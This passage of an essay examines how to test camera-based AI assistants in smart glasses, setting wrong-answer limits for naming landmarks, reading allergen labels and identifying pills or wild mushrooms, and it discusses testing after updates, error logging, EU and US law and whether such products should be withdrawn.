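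Doing better than withholding answers at random is an easy test, because the old version may already have had a usable measure of its uncertainty. A stricter test compares the two versions at equal coverage. If the old version gave a confidence score with each answer, the tester keeps its 120 most confident answers, to match the new version's 60% coverage, and counts the errors. If 12 are wrong, the old version's error rate is 10%, compared with 25% for the new version, and the manufacturer would have done better to keep the old model and raise its confidence cut-off.

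If the product gives no confidence score, the tester can vary the instructions, as described earlier, until the old version's coverage is close to the new version's, and then compare the errors. The tester has to run the old version's tests before the update arrives, because an owner usually can't go back to the old model.

### Checking what the update broke

Totals can also hide damage to answers that used to be right. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, even the ideal crop turned between 3 and 53 right answers wrong, depending on the model, the test and the picture size. The tester should therefore look at what happened to each question. For the invented update, the result might be:

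| Before the update | Right after | Wrong after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (120) | 88 | 4 | 28 |
| Wrong (40) | 1 | 25 | 14 |
| Abstained (40) | 1 | 1 | 38 |

The new version withheld 14 answers that had been wrong and 28 that had been right. On the 118 questions that both versions answered, the old one was right 92 times and the new one 89 times, so there is no sign that recognition improved.

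The four answers that went from right to wrong matter because a wearer who has heard the correct name of a medicine every morning for a month has probably stopped checking it. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since an assistant can change its answer without any update. Running the test twice on the old version shows how many changes to expect by chance. If two runs typically differ on three right answers, four new errors would not be unusual, but 28 new abstentions would be.

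The test should be repeated after every update, including unannounced ones. To catch those, the tester can ask the same 20 or 30 questions every week about objects that stay on the same shelf in the same light. If more answers change than usual, the tester runs the full set, with some new pictures mixed in. If the grading model has changed since the last test, it should also regrade the saved old answers, because a stricter grader may make the assistant look worse than before.

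## Deciding whether an assistant is good enough

A person may use the same glasses to identify a cathedral and to check a biscuit packet for nuts. Each use needs its own standard because a single score for the whole product can hide a failure in one of them. If a test has 990 questions about buildings, dogs and signs and ten about allergens, an assistant that gets every allergen question wrong can still score 99%.

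### How to set a limit

Setting a standard takes three estimates: the harm a wrong answer does, the value of a right one, and how easily the wearer can check. The value of a right answer decides whether the assistant should attempt the question at all. Harm and checking give the limit:

maximum wrong-answer rate = harmful outcomes the wearer would accept in a year ÷ (risky questions in a year × share of wrong answers acted on)

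The share acted on comes from a staged task like the one with the nut-allergic guest.

The standard must also specify what the assistant does when it is unsure. It can hedge, refer the wearer to a better source such as a pharmacist, or refuse to answer. The plant app Flora Incognita works roughly this way. It gives no name if its best score is below 0.2 and several names if the score is between 0.2 and 0.7, according to *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*. Those cut-offs suit a hobby, but riskier questions need higher cut-offs and a confidence score that reflects how often the assistant is right.

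### Naming a landmark

A tourist who hears the wrong name for a bridge loses very little, because a map or a plaque can correct the mistake in seconds. The right name saves the tourist from taking out a phone. If the tourist thinks one wrong name cancels out two right ones, then under the penalty rule described earlier, the assistant should answer plainly when it is more than 67% sure and hedge below that.

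A limit of wrong answers to 10% of questions seems reasonable here. The assistant should also answer at least 70% of questions correctly, so that it can't pass by staying silent. GPT-5 answered 30.5% of CRAG-MM questions wrongly, which is far over the limit, though many of those questions asked for harder facts than a name.

The acceptable error rate depends on how the answer is used, not on which object is being identified. A blind passenger who relies on a building's name to decide where to leave the bus needs a stricter limit than someone who can check the name on a plaque.

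### Finding an allergen on a label

If an assistant wrongly reports nuts in a packet, a shopper with a nut allergy puts back a harmless snack, but if it wrongly reports that the packet is nut-free, the shopper may end up in hospital. The strict limit should therefore apply only to the second error, measured as the share of products containing the allergen that the assistant reports as free of it.

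Suppose a shopper asks about five packets a week and one in five contains nuts, which makes 52 risky questions a year. Suppose also that the shopper would accept one dangerous mistake in 20 years, or 0.05 a year. A sighted shopper who nearly always reads the ingredients as well might act on only 5% of false all-clears, so the assistant could wrongly clear up to 0.05 ÷ (52 × 0.05), or about 2%, of the packets that contain nuts. A blind shopper with nobody to ask might act on every false all-clear, which lowers the limit to 0.05 ÷ 52, or about 0.1%.

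Published tests don't measure false all-clears, but they give little reason to expect a rate as low as 0.1%. In *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of how picture quality affects product descriptions, a GPT model read a pack of 90% lean ground beef as 93% lean, and a Gemini model read it as 96%. A listener would have no reason to doubt either figure, since both are plausible. *OmniFood-Bench* (2026) tested six models on cooking methods and portions of ingredients. GPT-5.1 scored 87.23% on raw fruit and vegetables, but every model did much worse on packaged food, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 42.86%. The benchmark doesn't test the reading of allergen lists. The diary study of blind app users is closer to that task, and it found false information in 34.6% of replies about text. A current model could have cut that figure to about 3.5% and still be far above the 0.1% limit.

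The assistant should therefore never say "nut-free". It can say "The list includes hazelnuts", because wrongly reporting an allergen does little harm. Otherwise it should read out the ingredients word for word, say whether both ends of the list are in the picture, and refer the wearer to a person who can see the packet. *A Conservative OCR-Enabled Workflow for R214 Sodium Screening* (2026) proposes a similar design for checking South African foods against legal salt limits. The software assigns the product to a category, checks the basis on which the label reports its figures, compares them with the limit for that category and gives a cautious result. A similar allergen checker would have two possible results, "contains" and "can't confirm".

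Even an assistant that reads labels perfectly can't detect what they leave out. In the EU, "may contain" warnings about allergen traces are mostly voluntary, so a product without a warning may still contain them.

### Identifying a pill or a wild mushroom

A wrong answer about a wild mushroom can kill, and the wearer usually cannot check it. The Department of Health in Victoria, Australia, says no home test can distinguish edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, according to *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*. The same article reports a study that tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven, and the worst was wrong more than nine times in ten. One result identified a mushroom as an apple. Accuracy fell sharply for mushrooms in undergrowth or poor light, and for young ones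 at the button stage.

Newer general models do no better at naming species. In September 2026 Quesma, a consultancy, gave nine of them 1,040 photographs of 55 species found in Poland and demanded five Latin names with no other text. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right with its first name 65% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 54% and GPT-5.6 Luna 30%. An earlier test by Quesma with the same kind of prompt shows which errors are dangerous:

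| Deadly species | Right name | Name of an edible species |
|---|---|---|
| Death cap | 46% | 17% |
| Funeral bell | 39% | 23% |
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% |
| Splendid webcap | 16% | 27% |
| Fatal dapperling | 5% | 32% |

The models most often mistook the splendid webcap for a chanterelle when they gave it an edible name.

The results are different when the models can answer freely. Quesma showed them 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species and asked "What mushroom is that?" They still gave many wrong names, but nearly always with advice not to eat the mushroom. Only one of the 3,240 answers was a dangerous error with no warning, when Gemini 3.8 Flash called a brown roll-rim a shiitake. The manufacturer's hidden instructions to the model therefore matter a great deal, because an assistant told to reply in one short sentence may leave out the warning. Some of Quesma's chat answers were hundreds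 of words long, so they don't establish how glasses would behave.

Another useful sign is whether the assistant asks for more evidence. GPT-6 Astra asked for another photograph or detail in 100% of cases when its guess was wrong, but also in 88% when it was right. Gemini asked in 81% of cases when it was wrong and 32% when it was right. Gemini's requests are a better indication that the guess is wrong, but it made no request for about one wrong guess in five, so Astra's approach is safer for mushrooms.

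There is less evidence on pills. *Evaluating Few-Shot Pill Recognition Under Visual Domain Shift* (2026) tested specialised recognisers that learn a new pill from very few examples. One had an accuracy of 0.989 in the standard test, but this fell to 0.131 when it had only one example of each pill and the pills overlapped. Training on cluttered pictures raised that to 0.406, and five examples of each pill raised it further, to 0.625. Several tablets in a palm look much more like the overlapping pictures than the standard ones.

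Other tests cover prescriptions. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) gave four leading models 200 prescriptions from Indian clinics. All four scored 20 to 29 points lower on the medicines than on the rest of the prescription, but stricter grading of the medicines accounts for at least as much of that gap as poorer reading does. In *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026), a small model running on a phone extracted 24 of 45 handwritten medicine names. Its predecessor had extracted two, and often gave the name of the clinic or doctor instead.

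Even a 0.01% limit on false all-clears may not be strict enough. Suppose 10,000 foragers each show an assistant ten poisonous mushrooms a year and act on 60% of its false all-clears. At that rate, six of them would still eat a poisonous mushroom every year. Public Citizen's *Mushrooming Risk* (2024) cites about 133,700 mushroom poisonings in the United States over roughly two decades, of which about 700 did significant harm and 52 were fatal. Most poisonings are evidently survivable, but these figures cover every kind of accident, so they can't show how dangerous it is to eat a mushroom because an app identified it as safe. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review, warns that apps can give false reassurance and delay treatment, and reports that the French health agency ANSES advises against relying on them to decide what to eat.

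The assistant should refuse to say whether a wild mushroom is edible. If someone is just curious, it can offer a tentative name, as long as it also names the dangerous lookalikes and says not to eat the mushroom. It can read out the letters stamped on a loose pill but should leave the name of the medicine to a pharmacist. If a child has already swallowed something, the assistant should first tell the user to ring the poisons centre.

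The table collects the standards. The limits are judgements, and a user with other priorities can change them.

| Use | Limit | Behaviour when sure | Behaviour when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark, for a tourist | 10% of all questions wrong | Answer | Hedge |
| Allergen, wearer reads the label too | 2% false all-clears | Read out the list; report allergens found | Ask for another picture |
| Allergen, wearer can't check | 0.1% false all-clears | The same, and refer to a sighted person | Refer |
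| Loose pill | 0.01% wrong medicine names | Read out the stamped letters; refer | Refer |
| Wild mushroom | 0.01% false all-clears | Tentative name, lookalikes, "don't eat it" | Refuse to name it |

### How much testing a strict limit takes

If an assistant has a true error rate *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* unrelated trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 trials, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a clean run of 300 rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, and nothing lower. The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and each error that does occur makes the test longer:

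| Limit | Trials with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

By this standard, Quesma's reassuring result proves little. Eight of the nine models made no unwarned dangerous errors in 360 photographs, but the true rate for each could still be as high as about 0.8%. Gemini made one, so its rate could be as high as about 1.3%. The photographs cover only 19 species, so many of them are related and the real uncertainty is larger.

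Landmarks are much easier. To show a wrong-answer rate below 10%, a tester needs 200 unrelated landmarks and no more than 12 wrong answers.

A test of how often an assistant makes a dangerous error should count only the cases where that error is possible. For example, an assistant can miss nuts only in a product that contains them. If one product in five does, a random sample of 3,000 products supplies about 600 trials, so it is better to choose products that contain nuts.

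An assistant that only just meets the limit will probably fail the test. Even an assistant with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the allowed 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. A manufacturer can improve those odds by planning a longer test that tolerates a few errors, but it has to decide how many before the test begins.

Grading is manageable. A grader as strict as GPT-4o was on WearVQA would raise about 90 false alarms in 3,000 trials, which a person can read in an afternoon. A person also needs to read a sample of the answers the grader passes.

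A rule that the assistant must never call a mushroom safe to eat is much easier to test than its ability to name the species. The tester has to know the species to check a name, but any "safe to eat" answer breaks the rule, whatever the mushroom is. FungiTastic, the collection that Quesma used, has 615,000 photographs. Testing 30,000 of them would cost about $550 at the price Quesma paid for GPT-6 Astra's short replies, and full answers would cost more. The tester should vary the question ("Can I put this in a risotto?") and add pictures taken with the glasses, since most of the collection presumably comes from ordinary cameras.

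### From one wearer to seven million

Meta sold seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025, according to ALDE Party's *Privacy fears as Meta's AI glasses record the public* (2026). As an illustration, if each pair had one wearer who asked one question a week about a picture, and 1% of the answers were wrong, wearers would get 70,000 wrong answers a week, or 10,000 a day.

Each wearer would hear a wrong answer about once in two years. Hardly anyone would conclude from experience that the product had a problem, and a reviewer with a month to test it would probably find no errors. Only the manufacturer could see all 70,000 weekly errors. If even one question in 1,000 is about an allergen, 70 of those errors concern allergens.

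A wearer and a regulator can reasonably disagree about whether the same error rate is acceptable, because a risk that is small for one person shopping can still put several people in hospital every week across all users.

### After the product is on sale

A manufacturer that wants to learn from errors has to log them, but pictures from glasses show other people's faces, letters and kitchens. It can log most of the useful information without the picture, including the date, the model version, the type of question, whether the assistant answered, hedged or refused, and whether the wearer objected. The picture can stay on the phone for a day or so, and go to the manufacturer only if the wearer chooses to report the answer and has seen what will be sent.

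Wearers also need to know where the report goes. *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* describes one pair that sent traffic to a server in China although its app's privacy statement named Singapore.

Wearers can't report errors they don't notice, so the assistant also has to be tested regularly on staged objects. The weekly check of 20 or 30 familiar objects, described earlier, catches large changes but not rare dangers. If an update raised the rate of false all-clears from 0.1% to 1%, 30 trials would have only a 26% chance of including even one. The manufacturer should therefore rerun the full set of dangerous questions before releasing each update, and the old result should no longer count once the model changes.

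Updates can change an assistant's behaviour as well as its accuracy. With forced answers, GPT-6 Astra named more mushrooms correctly than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (54% against 42%). With free answers on the poisonous species, it named fewer (32% against 42%). A manufacturer that looked at only one of these tests would misjudge the update.

Buyers should get the test results in a form they can use. A notice on the box or in the app might read, with invented figures: "Misidentifies packaged food in 4 of 100 cases (tested on 500 products with the 3 November 2026 software). Not tested for allergens. Will not tell you whether a mushroom is safe to eat." The allergen sentence is probably the most useful.

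### Warnings and terms of use

Manufacturers now give buyers much vaguer information. In its terms of use from December 2024, OpenAI tells users not to treat its output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. In its additional terms for generative AI, from August 2023, Google warns of inaccurate content and tells users not to rely on it for medical advice. Neither document gives an error rate for any task or makes clear to a wearer whether reading a medicine box counts as medical advice.

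Sales pages make more confident claims. The App Store page for *Mushroom Identifier Fungus ID* advertises "fast, accurate, and reliable information" to people who wonder whether a mushroom is safe to eat. The page for a rival app, *Picture Mushroom*, says it will warn of "some toxic mushrooms". The word "some" is honest but easy to miss when reading in a hurry, and a forager needs a warning about all of them. It is unclear whether either app was among the 12 in the study reported from Victoria.

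A warning works best inside the answer, because someone using the assistant in a wood is unlikely to reread the terms of use. The free answers that Quesma collected show that models can give the warning at the right moment if the product allows it.

### What the law requires

No EU or US law sets a maximum wrong-answer rate for a camera assistant. The rules work through broader duties.

**EU product safety.** Since December 2024, the General Product Safety Regulation has allowed companies to sell consumers only safe products. A product must be safe in reasonably foreseeable use, so a manufacturer can't ignore the possibility that users will ask about allergens just because the manual doesn't mention it. The safety assessment considers warnings, the needs of vulnerable users and any functions that learn or change. Manufacturers must analyse the risks before sale, act if a product turns out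 to be dangerous, and report accidents that cause death or serious harm to health.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under rules from 1985. The new directive counts software as a product and lets people claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A tourist who is told the wrong name for a bridge, and suffers none of these harms, has no claim under it. Terms of use can't exclude this liability, and the manufacturer remains responsible for defects that its own updates introduce. A court can also order the manufacturer to hand over evidence and, if it refuses, presumes that the product was defective, which gives manufacturers another reason to keep good logs.

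It is less certain whether a false statement makes a product defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing a harmful health tip was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the information. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes the content of digital files such as e-books. I expect courts to treat an assistant's answers differently, because the software's purpose is to produce them, but the directive is too new for any court to have ruled on it.

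The AI Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. Their providers must state measured accuracy in the instructions, which is the rule that would help buyers of camera assistants most. But an assistant that names everyday objects will usually fall outside that group, unless it counts as a medical device or as a safety component of another product. Its provider mainly has to make clear that the user is dealing with an AI, which hardly helps someone who bought AI glasses.

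The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and companies need evidence for factual claims about performance. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when tests on general text found 53% accuracy. It is harder to bring this kind of case against a manufacturer that makes no numerical claim.

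Injured users can sue under state law, but the plaintiffs lost in a precedent that closely resembles the mushroom case. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable because the ideas in a book are not a product. The judges distinguished books from technical tools such as aeronautical charts. They suggested that software that fails to do its job might be treated like a chart, which a camera assistant seems to resemble more than it does a book.

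### Warnings or withdrawal

The Dutch authority left the glasses on sale. Its vice-chair, Monique Verdier, argued that banning everything gives some breathing space at first but can't last, and that society has to build awareness and resilience, Leudal.nieuws.nl reports. The authority can fine companies for unlawful use of personal data, but a full ban is up to product safety authorities, according to InternetUA.

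Bits of Freedom finds this feeble. Its director, Evelyn Austin, writes that people can get product reviews from consumer organisations, and that the authority's one clear task is to protect citizens by enforcing privacy law. She argues that the glasses should come off the market if filming others with them is almost always illegal, and adds that a majority of the Dutch lower house wants them gone.

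That argument is about bystanders, and better recognition would not answer it, because glasses that never misidentified anything would still film people in the street. Only someone who rejects Austin's view of privacy still needs the error rates to decide whether an assistant is good enough.

Considering errors alone, the argument for withdrawal is that warnings don't work well enough. The study of Twitter captions found that people act on confident answers even after hearing that some will be wrong. Buyers can't avoid the worst products because the authority didn't name any of the six. No manufacturer has published close to 3,000 error-free trials on allergens, so the public is in effect doing the testing.

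The case for keeping the glasses on sale is that most questions are harmless and blind wearers benefit greatly. Withdrawing the glasses would prevent people from using them to read menus and street signs, as well as to identify mushrooms. The Bundesrat, the upper house of the German parliament, has suggested banning devices that can record unnoticed, except as aids for people with disabilities, according to *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses*. That would be an odd way to deal with wrong answers, since the glasses would remain with the people least able to check what they are told.

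For misidentification, withdrawing single functions makes more sense than withdrawing the product. The answers come from a server, so a manufacturer can stop its assistant overnight, on every pair already sold, from telling users that a mushroom is edible or a food is free of allergens. It can restore the function once it has evidence that the answers are reliable. A VLM has no separate mushroom function to switch off, so the manufacturer has to rely on a refusal rule, which will sometimes fail. But a regulator can test the rule with a few thousand photographs and no mycologist, because the test only checks whether the assistant refuses. If the rule keeps failing, or the manufacturer won't adopt one, the case for withdrawing the whole product becomes much stronger.
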